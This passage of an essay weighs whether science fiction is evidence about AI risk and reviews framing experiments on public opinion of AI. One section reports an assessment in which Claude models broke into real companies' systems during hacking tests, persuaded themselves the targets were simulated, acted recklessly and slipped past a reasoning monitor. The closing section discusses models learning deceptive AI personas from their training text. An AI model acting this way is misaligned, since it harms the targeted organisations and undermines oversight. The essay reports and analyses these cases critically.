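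Chiang is persuasive about jobs. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) describes an AI assistant that could give each doctor more time to listen to patients, or let managers give one doctor five times as many patients and sack the other four. The software is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine how it is used. But the essay also lists faults that have little to do with who owns the software, such as mixing up facts and being fooled by stupid tricks. A chatbot that invents a dosage is as dangerous in a Danish hospital as in an American one. Other faults have both technical and commercial causes. Chatbots flatter people partly because training them to behave well is hard, and partly because their developers want to please customers.

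### What a resemblance can prove

On the metaphor view, stories about the future describe the world their authors know, and authors choose plots for drama without considering how probable they are. A technology's resemblance to a story is therefore no evidence about what the technology will do.

Chiang, by contrast, uses the resemblance between an imagined AI and real companies to explain the danger away. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander objected to this in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He noted that people call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but no astronomer ever took that as a reason to doubt that black holes exist. He also showed how easy it is to find such likenesses. Many Hollywood celebrities warn about global warming, and Hollywood has plenty of sins of its own, so a clever essayist could present the warming as a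 projection of Hollywood's guilt, even though the climate would still be warming. Alexander added that Silicon Valley's billionaires took up the theory of dangerous AI only after philosophers and scientists had. That is a fair correction, although the theory could be just as true if the billionaires had invented it.

Some of Alexander's readers replied that Chiang was writing about capitalism and only using AI to illustrate it. That is true of most of the essay, but Chiang makes one argument about AI itself. He finds it odd that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would never consider whether covering it in strawberries was a good idea. He calls this ability to step back "insight", and says that corporations lack it too, even though the people who run them presumably have it. This comparison weakens his argument, because if a company full of insightful people can pursue a bad goal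 when nothing rewards them for stopping, then intelligence doesn't guarantee restraint, and there is no obvious reason why it would in a machine.

### The same argument from people who fear AI

Some of the people most worried about AI are also the most impatient with stories about it. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people answered more than half the time with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He thinks such stories mislead even people who know they are invented. Nobody who watched the *Terminator* films hid in a shelter on the date they gave for nuclear war. Yet when someone mentions a very clever AI, viewers ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if recalling events in a distant country. Yudkowsky once made the same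 mistake. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel to show that linking brains to computers would not help much, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character was fictional.

Yudkowsky argues that a story cannot be a forecast because its author cannot write "I don't know". To show this, he parodies a space adventure whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45%. Nobody would read it, so a writer has to choose one weapon and one outcome, however unsure.

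He also thinks films determine which possibilities people consider. The future could go so many ways that most of the work of forecasting is picking out a few that deserve attention. Somebody who begins by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* has let a scriptwriter make that selection. Similarly, a person who asks whether an AI will turn on its maker, as the creature does in *Frankenstein*, has already assumed that there will be one maker and one AI, and that the AI will resent its maker.

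In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom called a related error "good-story bias". If people judge what is realistic partly by what they have seen in films, they will overrate disasters that make good films, such as an invasion that heroes beat back. Humanity suddenly dying out without warning may be much more probable, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch", so people rarely see it in films and may dismiss it as far-fetched. Bostrom suggests giving more credence to dull scenarios and less to dramatic ones. He adds that this might raise the estimate of the total risk, since everyone dies in some of the dull scenarios. He introduces the bias as a supposition and does not measure it. If it exists, people who have seen too many films about killer robots may be worrying about the wrong danger while still underestimating the total risk.

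### Two calculations

Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that a new technology is dangerous in a particular way, and then notices that many films and novels depict that danger. How much this should change the estimate depends on how often people would tell such stories if the danger were real, compared with how often they would if it were not.

If 100 of 1,000 technologies are dangerous and the other 900 are safe, and 80% of each group inspires horror stories, there will be stories about 80 dangerous technologies and 720 safe ones. A technology with a horror story then has a 10% chance of being dangerous (80 in 800), the same as a technology picked at random from all 1,000.

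Unlike the stories, a laboratory test might give a bad result for 60% of dangerous technologies and only 20% of safe ones. Among 100 dangerous technologies and 900 safe ones, that is 60 bad results for the dangerous ones and 180 for the safe ones, so a technology that fails the test has a 60 in 240, or 25%, chance of being dangerous. The odds of danger rise from 1:9 to 3:9 because a bad result is three times as likely if the technology is dangerous. One such test does not prove much, but it is stronger evidence than any number of films that would have been made whether or not the technology was dangerous.

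The assumption that people tell such stories equally often whether or not the danger is real has some historical support. For years, people compared IVF and modified food to Frankenstein, but neither produced the disaster that the name implied. Leaded petrol poisoned people for most of the twentieth century, and the gases in refrigerators damaged the ozone layer, but neither inspired a famous monster story. Perhaps writers notice real dangers a little more often than imaginary ones. If stories were a tenth more common about real dangers than about imaginary ones, the 10% would rise to about 11%.

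The second calculation concerns the probability of a whole plot. Victor destroys the creature's companion because he foresees a race of devils. For that to happen, she must come to life, the two must stay together, they must be able to have children, the children must be hostile to people, and people must fail to stop them. If each of these five steps has an even chance, independent of the others, the probability of the whole sequence is 1 in 32, or about 3%. The story convinces because every step sounds plausible, but each one makes the whole less likely.

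Readers tend to mistake a more detailed story for a more likely one, because detail makes it vivid. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that even professional forecasters made this mistake. One group judged how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Another judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario included the break in relations and so could not be more likely than the break alone.

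Multiplying can also understate the danger, since the steps in a real chain of events usually affect one another. If the first step has an even chance, and each later step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, Victor's catastrophe has about a 20% chance. The 3% figure also covers only one route to the ending. Children who bore people no ill will might still crowd them out, so the full risk includes the chances of all the other routes. Splitting a warning into enough steps can make any danger look tiny. And even a 3% chance that humanity dies out would be a very good reason to stop work, so a low number does not show that Victor chose wrongly.

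### Stories that carry an argument

A story can also explain how something works, which qualifies the metaphor view. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice to warn about machines that learn. Left alone, the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, but he does not know the spell to stop it and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener's modern equivalent was a machine that learns to play a war game. If the rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival.

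Wiener also liked W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for money and receive it as compensation for their son's death. He observed that magic "grants you what you ask for, not what you should have asked ..." (quoted by the publisher Urbanomic). He expected the same trouble outside fairy tales, wherever two very different kinds of agent work together towards one purpose (Rose-Hulman, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*).

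Wiener's argument about rules and scores doesn't depend on Goethe's poem about the apprentice, and the poem isn't evidence for it. The poem is useful as an illustration because the broom is obedient and has no malice, which people forget when they picture a wicked robot. Engineers could also look for the mechanism in real machines, and they found it in OpenAI's boat-racing program, which kept scoring points while its boat was on fire.

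This suggests that a comparison is useful if some reason to believe its warning remains once the story is taken away. Some reason remains in the case of the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", but very little remains for the warning that scientists who play God will suffer for it. *Frankenstein* falls somewhere between. Shelley attributes the creature's violence to years of rejection, but that cause applies to an AI only if it can suffer or has learned to act as though it does.

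The literary scholar Seo-Young Chu objects to the metaphor view on different grounds. In *Do Metaphors Dream of Literal Sleep?* (2010), she argues that science fiction represents things that are real but hard to grasp, such as the global economy, cyberspace or the after-effects of trauma. On Le Guin's account, a writer invents something strange to describe something familiar. Chu thinks that the thing itself is often strange, and that plain realism would describe it badly. Present-day AI fits her account. One model can hold thousands of conversations at once, has no body, and works by means that its makers only partly understand. A novelist who wrote about it as if it were office life would leave out most of what is odd about it. Science fiction may therefore give people the best sense they can get of what AI is like, but Chu's theory does not help them judge how likely it is to do harm.

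Some authors also meant to predict. H. G. Wells began to do so in earnest with *Anticipations* in 1901, according to the journal *Science Fiction Studies*. In that book he could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocate its crew and sink. But in *The World Set Free* (1914) he described cities destroyed by "atomic bombs", three decades before Hiroshima. He had been reading the chemist Frederick Soddy on the energy stored in radium. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932, and the following year he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release that energy. Le Guin's rule that science fiction "isn't about the future" is wrong about Wells. Still, Soddy's work would have been a better guide than the novel for a reader in 1914 who wanted to know whether to believe in atomic bombs.

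Conley (2018) argues in *An Age of Frankenstein* that stories can be useful without coming true. In her view, novels such as Shelley's and Huxley's let people rehearse their response to a technology before it arrives, and the British had been thinking about test-tube babies long before Louise Brown was born. This is a real benefit, and it answers the common complaint that ethics and law always lag behind science. Yudkowsky's warning still applies, though. A public that had rehearsed with *Brave New World* was ready to discuss state hatcheries and castes of identical workers, but Parliament had to decide what scientists might do with a few surplus embryos in their first two weeks.

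### "It's only science fiction"

In "The Extinction of Man", an essay collected in 1897, Wells wrote about the chance that another species might one day replace humanity. He complained that if a writer put this "sober probability" into a story, every reviewer in London would call the theme "utterly impossible". Such dismissals are still common. The introduction to an essay on AI by the psychologist Steven Pinker lists Frankenstein, the sorcerer's apprentice and HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*, alongside the population bomb and the Y2K bug, suggesting that AI is one more scare of a familiar kind.

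The first calculation shows what is wrong with this. If stories are equally common whether or not a danger is real, finding one leaves a 10% estimate at 10%. Saying that a warning must be false because it sounds like a film treats the film as evidence, which is the same mistake as believing the warning because of the film. Pinker's list also puts Frankenstein, a character in a novel, alongside the Y2K bug, a real fault in how computers stored dates. Programmers spent years repairing it, and people still disagree about how much trouble it would have caused otherwise.

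People also tend to dismiss only the gloomy predictions in this way. Mulkay found that supporters of embryo research called gloomy predictions science fiction, but nobody said this of the supporters' own predictions of cures. Hopeful stories about AI, in which it cures every disease and nobody has to work, are no better as evidence than the frightening ones.

"It's only science fiction" is a fair reply to someone whose only reason for worry is a film. Pinker has a better argument than the list, and others can examine it. He says that AI horror stories "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", and that natural selection produced the urge to dominate in one species of primate, so a machine need not share it. This is a strong argument against fears of robots that rebel out of pride, but it hardly applies to Wiener's broom, which did harm without any urge to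 dominate.

### What a forecast about AI can use

The scientists who warned against mirror life gave a reason for each step, so critics knew what to test. People who warn about AI can now do something similar, because they have records of what AI systems have done. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which versions of its AI model, Claude, broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking skill. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open.

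When Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly written that everything around it was simulated, and the company took this to be what the model believed. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence to see whether the models' behaviour would change. Stronger signs that the systems were real made Claude Mythos 5, the most worrying model, more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model had originally stopped on its own after identifying the systems as real, but it carried on in most reruns. A third identified its target as a real company and assumed that it had permission to attack. It made that assumption much less often when the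 researchers added hints that it lacked permission.

Anthropic concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were reckless in pursuit of the task. It found no sign that they had goals of their own, worked with other AI systems or tried to hide what they had done. Someone who knew AI only from films would have been looking for revenge or rebellion. What happened is closer to Wiener's broom, except that a broom cannot talk itself out of noticing the flood. (Whether models pick up such habits partly from stories in their training data is a question about the models, and does not affect how to weigh the incidents.)

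The assessment supports only part of the argument about losing control of AI. It is good evidence that a capable model may do serious harm while trying to finish an ordinary assignment, since such harm would be much less likely if training reliably taught restraint. It also weakens the case for relying on monitors that read a model's reasoning. One such monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it, like the model, to conclude that nothing was real, although other monitors would have caught it. The four cases do not support the claim that models scheme against their makers.

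Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as bad, so such events were rare. But when it rebuilt the situation as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The scan counted only cases where a model both met these conditions and behaved this way, so it doesn't measure how models tend to behave once they meet them, as the test does. The newer models acted harmfully in the test only after stating that the setting was simulated. This time they were right, so it is uncertain whether they would do the same to a real company.

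Other reasons for caution are that one outside firm built all the tests that went wrong, and that the models ran without the protections Anthropic puts on its public products. Anthropic was also judging its own work. It uses the findings to argue for slower AI development, but a reader may accept the findings and still reject that argument. Anthropic has given METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation. METR may correct the September account, which corrected the July one.

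A forecaster can use evidence like this to make predictions that can soon be checked, such as that Anthropic's next model will act harmfully in fewer than 30% of runs of the same test, or that some developer will report a new break-in during testing within a year. The evidence is much less useful for estimating the chance of a worldwide catastrophe. That chance depends partly on whether people could regain control of a system that was actively resisting them, which none of the four incidents tested.

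## What experiments show about fiction, framing and opinion

A story can change what people think of a technology even when it is poor evidence about that technology. Edwards believed that Huxley had turned the public against embryo research, and people who say "Frankenfood" presumably hope to put others off genetically modified food. Psychologists and communication researchers test such beliefs by giving different words, pictures or films to randomly assigned groups and comparing their opinions. Their best-known experiments test single metaphors, warnings that a technology will escape control, and films about robots. These experiments do not use Frankenstein's name, so they are evidence about this kind of story rather than about Frankenstein itself.

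### A beast or a virus

The boldest claim for the power of metaphor comes from research on crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people what a city should do about a real wild beast or a real virus. People wanted to hunt the beast and cage or kill it, but to find the source of the virus and teach residents how to protect themselves. The researchers then gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. The statistics were identical, but half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. Readers of the beast version leaned more towards catching and jailing criminals, and readers of the virus version more towards reducing poverty and improving schools.

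In further experiments, changing a single word ("Crime is a beast" or "Crime is a virus") was enough to produce the effect. Thinking of a synonym for either word before reading a report without the metaphor made no difference, so merely having animals or illness in mind could not explain the result. The metaphor also affected which of the city's problems people chose to investigate, but only when it came at the start of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that an opening metaphor shapes how people read what follows. Readers did not notice the metaphor's influence and said that the crime figures had influenced them. In a follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the pair reported that the metaphor swayed even people who could not remember it.

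If they are right, a headline with "Frankenfood" in it could affect how people interpret every fact in the article. But Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, three researchers in Amsterdam, failed to reproduce the result in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They noticed that the Addison report was full of other metaphors, such as the city's "defense systems have weakened", which suits an attack or an infection and so reinforced the single word. The original experiments also had no version without a beast or a virus, and nobody had asked the participants' opinions beforehand.

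Steen and colleagues wrote a plainer report, added a version that simply called crime "a problem", and in two of their four experiments asked for opinions before and after reading. The metaphor made no difference. Reading about crime made people keener on enforcement whichever version they read. The first three experiments each had a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one, so the team ran the fourth with enough people to detect a small effect and still did not find one.

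In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that opinion on crime had shifted since their earlier experiments and that the metaphors still had an influence. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers sort the answers. In 2013 Thibodeau and Boroditsky had counted neighbourhood watch schemes as enforcement, though someone who thinks of crime as a virus might well choose them as community work. Stephanie Van Stee's 2018 meta-analysis of experiments comparing metaphorical with literal messages found that the metaphorical ones were slightly more persuasive on average. A single word may therefore move opinion a little, in some texts and on some questions, but it is very unlikely to have turned Europe against genetically modified soya.

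### One sentence about AI

Most people have firmer opinions about crime than about a technology they hardly know, so a frame might have more influence on what they think of AI. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a nationally representative survey of 1,936 American adults, conducted from 17 to 27 March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group also read that, according to some people, AI can make people safer, improve lives and "solve many of the world's problems", which researchers call the social progress frame. Another group read that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". This is the Pandora's box or "Frankenstein's monster" frame, which presents a technology as escaping control and leading to disaster. A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

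Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures. Participants saw either no pictures, an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's assistant Siri, two friendly household robots, or the killer machines of the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The four texts and four picture conditions made sixteen combinations. Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI altogether. The researchers turned the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

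Average support was 2.59 after the progress sentence, 2.55 after both sentences, 2.50 after neither, and 2.41 after the Pandora's box sentence. Only the gap between the progress and Pandora's box groups was too large to put down to chance. It was about a sixth of a standard deviation (d = 0.17). A randomly chosen person from the progress group would be more favourable than one from the Pandora's box group about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the sentences had no effect. Neither of these groups differed reliably from the people who read neither sentence, so it is unclear whether the Pandora's box sentence lowered support, the progress sentence raised it, or both.

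The pictures of film villains had no effect on their own. But support was lowest (2.22) when they appeared with the Pandora's box sentence, and highest (2.70) when the pictures of the smart speaker and Siri appeared with the progress sentence. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people did not know what to conclude from a picture until they read a text with the same message. *The Sun*'s 1987 report on embryo research also paired a picture, a Frankenstein still, with a text that had the same message.

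The half-point gap probably exaggerates the effect. Each combination had only about 120 people, and with sixteen groups of that size, chance alone would usually produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the highest and the lowest. But the text and pictures agreed in both of the extreme combinations, as one would expect if the explanation were right. The researchers asked for opinions immediately, so nobody knows how long this modest effect lasted.

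### Four hundred words about AI

Other American researchers suspected that one sentence was too little to change many minds. In May 2024 they ran a similar experiment with 3,165 people and much longer texts. One group read a 426-word mock news article about the benefits of AI, another read a 405-word one about its risks, and a third read only a definition. Both articles covered the same subjects, including health care, jobs, public safety and education. According to the first, AI would give every pupil personal teaching. According to the second, students might no longer learn to write and would spend more time with their devices than with teachers.

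On a seven-point scale, the hopeful article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points compared with the definition alone, and the gloomy one lowered it by 0.67. The gap between the two articles was about 15% of the length of the scale, compared with less than 5% between the two sentences of 2020. The gloomy article also made people more supportive of federal regulation, less trusting of science, and more likely to agree that scientists should understand all possible problems before they release more AI, which is a strong form of the precautionary principle. The hopeful article had no detectable effect on these three opinions.

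A longer text might have more effect because an article with five or six arguments is more likely to contain one that matters to a particular reader. It can also be more specific, and a parent may worry more about a child who never learns to write than about the end of humanity. Bingaman and colleagues mention research on nanotechnology in which frames had more effect when they named risks or benefits to individuals. The two articles changed the length, the number of arguments and the amount of detail at once, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered.

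An article also gives reasons. Someone who changes their mind after learning how facial recognition can go wrong has responded to an argument, possibly a good one, while the phrase "some say" gives a reader very little to go on. The larger effect therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are easier to manipulate than the 2020 experiment suggested.

Some of it may also come from the method. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but this rule could not apply to people who read only the definition. That left 1,330 people in the definition-only group, compared with 829 and 877 in the two article groups. The article groups therefore contained only fairly patient readers, who may already have differed from the definition-only group before the experiment. The comparison between the two articles is safer because the rule applied equally to both.

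The effect of a frame also depends on what people already think and know. In a 2023 experiment in Belgium, Bjorn Kleizen and colleagues found that people's existing attitudes to government, privacy and AI mattered more than the information they received about public AI projects. In a German experiment published in 2026, people who read an article presenting AI as progress trusted AI more. The framing had a less direct influence on the opinions of a second group, who used a chatbot themselves.

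### Watching the films

The effects of films are harder to measure because people choose which ones to watch. Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of twelve robot films they had seen. People who had seen more of the films thought better of real robots, whether the robots in the films were friendly or hostile. Three films with likeable robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, were each associated with warmer attitudes, and no film with a menacing robot was associated with colder ones.

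The correlation was 0.28, so the number of films seen accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. Riek and colleagues suggest that people may get used to robots by watching them, as they sometimes lose a prejudice by meeting members of another group. But they admit that people who enjoy science fiction are probably already interested in technology. The sample was also unusual, because nearly half of the participants had dressed up and come to a London warehouse to see a film whose title the organisers had kept secret.

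Surveying the same people twice gives better evidence because it shows whose opinions change. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,205 of the March 2020 respondents again later that year. How much science fiction people watched predicted neither their opinion of AI in March nor how it changed afterwards. People who followed technology news became somewhat more favourable towards AI. This may be because 55% of the news stories in the researchers' sample presented AI as progress and only 33% as a Pandora's box.

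Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who followed technology news closely, the researchers' model predicted support of 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who hardly watched any. But fans who often talked about technology with friends and family had a predicted score of 1.77, compared with 2.65 for fans who rarely did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that menacing films give people more to talk about than reassuring ones. That is plausible, but a theory of how films work needs stronger support, since all such combinations together explained less than 1% of the variation in opinion.

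The same survey recorded what came to mind when people thought about AI. Nearly half gave general answers such as "robots" or "computers". About 13% mentioned dangers, and 11% mentioned science fiction, most often the *Terminator* films. Those who mentioned science fiction were no more opposed to AI than other respondents.

Science fiction fans often like the technologies the genre warns about. In *Artists or art thieves?* (2024), Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues found that Americans who watched more science fiction were more in favour of AI image generators. In another American survey, from February 2024, heavier viewers were more in favour of uploading human minds to computers, although the television series *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds being enslaved and tortured. These findings do not prove that watching science fiction increased support, since an enthusiasm for technology could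 explain both the viewing and the opinion.

Weapons may be an exception. In a survey published in 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked Americans about fully autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. Reminding people of popular culture before the questions strengthened this link among those who had seen many of the films. People chose for themselves which films to watch, but the researchers assigned the reminder at random, so its effect is better evidence that films can affect opinion. Young and Carpenter also chose films relevant to the question. A survey that asks only how often people watch science fiction groups the Terminator with the harmless robots of *Star Wars*, and their effects may cancel out.

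The cleanest way to test a film's effect is to assign viewers to films at random. Appel, Krause and colleagues did this in *Meaning Through Fiction* with 56 students, who each watched one of two films. *Robot & Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him, while *Safety Not Guaranteed* involves a time machine but no robots. Students who saw the robot film had a clearer idea than the others of how robots might help old people, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference remained two weeks later. But they were not detectably more willing to use such a robot.

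Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that science fiction leads to greater acceptance, in three steps. The film gave students a clearer idea of care robots, students with a clearer idea were more likely to feel that such robots suited their own lives, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. Random assignment supports only the first step. The other two are correlations, which could arise if students who already liked robots scored high on every measure. With only 56 participants, the study also cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Appel and colleagues suggest that the clearer idea may have put some students off, and that a film about human hubris might have led to less favorable responses to the robot.

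They also describe experiments by David Rapp and his colleagues, who found that people use information from stories to answer questions about the real world, but do so less when the story is a fantasy. This gives Yudkowsky some support, since people do treat fiction as evidence, though they seem to discount it when its world is very unlike their own.

### What people can picture

Fiction may affect what people can imagine more than what they believe. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom was studying science or engineering. They interviewed 30 in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other 30 in 2024 and 2025. Each student described a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, regardless of how likely these were, and separately said what they expected to happen.

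Students easily described bad futures, with burning cities, wars against machines, and people with nothing left to do. About a third sometimes just named a film, as in "Like the Matrix!", and assumed that the interviewer could fill in the rest. Their descriptions of good futures were mostly brief and modest, with better hospitals and robots to wash the dishes. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, though only 15 said they liked it. One student remarked, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those had mentioned it.

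Few of the students took the films as predictions. Two thought science fiction highly realistic, six thought it entirely unrealistic, and most said it exaggerated a real problem. They tended to put the worst outcomes one or two hundred years away. A few found the films so negative that they had become more favourable to AI. In the later interviews, students relied more on their own experience of programs such as ChatGPT, and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought the new programs made the old films look less far-fetched, while others thought the programs showed how much the films exaggerated.

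Vicsek and Pinter call the difference between the vivid bad futures and the thin good ones an "imagination gap". They blame a shortage of hopeful stories, and worry that people who cannot picture a good future will not work towards one. They suggest exercises in which people agree on a future they want and then work out the steps to reach it.

The interviews are good evidence that the gap exists, at least among these students, but weaker evidence that films cause it. Trouble may be easier to describe than contentment. One student made a similar point, that a future in which everyone is satisfied has less potential for drama. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask similar students about a technology with no famous horror films, such as batteries. If the bad futures were just as vivid and the good ones just as thin, films would not be the main cause.

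### Americans' own comparisons

When people choose their own metaphors for AI, they seldom choose a monster. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about 1,000 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept 11,790 answers and sorted most of them into twenty groups, first by computer and then by hand. The most common comparisons were with a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9% and an assistant and a robot at 8% each. A few of the robot answers referred to the *Terminator* films. Genies and children made up 4% each, gods 1% and thieves 0.5%.

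None of the twenty groups consists of monsters. The child is the closest to Shelley's story and might have led people to the abandonment reading and a parent's duties, but most of those who chose it meant that AI learns and grows. One described a child, much happier than the creature, that still has to learn but enjoys producing answers and "is proud of it".

Cheng and colleagues also used language models to score each answer, and found that over the period the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer, but 8% less suggestive of competence. More people compared AI to a teacher or a friend, and fewer to a computer. People who chose warm metaphors tended to trust AI more, and those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. The researchers do not claim that the metaphors caused the trust, and people who already trust a chatbot may well be more likely to call it a friend.

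The lack of monsters among the metaphors is partly due to the wording of the question. Cheng and colleagues asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, and someone who fears AI may still think it works like a search engine. In a YouGov poll from March 2024, 42% of Americans expected AI to have negative effects on society and 27% expected positive ones. In another survey, published in 2025, Americans thought worse of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, chiefly because they believed AI research was causing unintended consequences. People criticize Victor Frankenstein for much the same reason, but the respondents could express this concern without referring to him.

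### Is the fear Western?

Some roboticists think the fear that Asimov called the Frankenstein complex is a Western trait. They say Europeans and Americans grew up with Frankenstein, while the Japanese grew up with Astro Boy, the kindly robot child of Osamu Tezuka's comics. Frédéric Kaplan, who worked on robots for Sony, explored this contrast in his 2004 article "Who Is Afraid of the Humanoid?" But Japan also has popular fiction about dangerous technology, such as the 1954 film Godzilla, in which nuclear tests awaken a monster.

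Tatsuya Nomura and his colleagues designed the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire to measure fear of humanoid robots, and first reported on it in 2012. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements about general anxiety, dangers to society, trust in the developers, and hopes for robots in daily life. One statement is that developing such robots is a blasphemy against nature, which matches the reading of Frankenstein as a warning against overreach. When Nomura, Dag Syrdal and Kerstin Dautenhahn compared answers from Japan and Britain in 2015, the British were more negative.

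Other comparisons do not fit the theory. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave a different questionnaire to 467 people in seven countries and reported in 2007 that the Japanese were less positive about robots than the stereotype suggests. The Americans were the most positive and the Mexicans the most negative. About half of the participants came from online groups for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they poorly represented the populations of their countries.

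In 2009 Karl MacDorman and his colleagues compared staff at a Japanese and an American university. To avoid relying only on what people say about themselves, they used a test that measures how quickly people associate one idea with another. The Japanese staff had much more experience of robots, yet both groups more readily associated pleasant things with humans than with robots, and weapons with robots than with humans. The team concluded that history, economics and government policy probably explain Japan's many robots better than any special affection for them.

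More recent surveys reach far more people and ask about AI, which need not have a body. In a Pew Research Center poll of 25 countries in spring 2025, 50% of adults in the United States were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. The gap between these two countries seems to support the theory, though about half of Brazilians were also mainly concerned. Differences between countries also partly reflect how people answer surveys, since people in some places avoid strong statements on any subject.

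Films are unlikely to explain the gap between Americans and South Koreans, because South Koreans have also been watching *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* for decades. Vicsek and Pinter note that researchers have found the influence of Western science fiction all over the world, though some Asian countries also have distinct traditions. Wealth may matter more than films or local traditions. In 2025 researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones, and Japan was among the least trusting countries.

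## Stories about AI as training data for AI

Films and novels about dangerous machines seem to have only modest effects on what people think of AI. But developers also train AI systems on these stories, along with much of what people have put online. Some researchers suspect that a system trained on enough stories about machines that turn on people becomes more likely to act like those machines.

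### How a model learns what an AI does

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a text, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. After training on hundreds of billions of words, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. It can complete a recipe from the first few lines, and it will probably introduce a ghost if those lines come from a ghost story.

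Developers turn a pretrained model into a chatbot through post-training. They show it examples of helpful replies, then let it practise and reinforce whatever earns good scores. They are trying to give it the consistent character of a useful assistant that refuses dangerous requests. But post-training cannot cover every situation, and in an unfamiliar one the model may continue the text as it learned to in pretraining. If the text describes an AI whose owners are about to switch it off, the model may write that the AI fights back, because people have written many stories in which that happens.

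A model can also learn a behavior from a description alone. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements, including that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes it. When they later told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

In March 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that a model trained to predict blog posts about AIs with bad goals may become more likely to adopt bad goals. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Turner later told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that misbehaving models often do what people online had predicted. Those predictions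 may have been correct, researchers may find only the misbehaviour they look for, or the models may have learned the misbehaviour from the predictions.

At least one example from a commercial model points to the last explanation. While training Claude 4, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's own research rather than from a novel, probably because transcripts of that research were public and had ended up in the training text.

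### Four models that differed in what they read about AI

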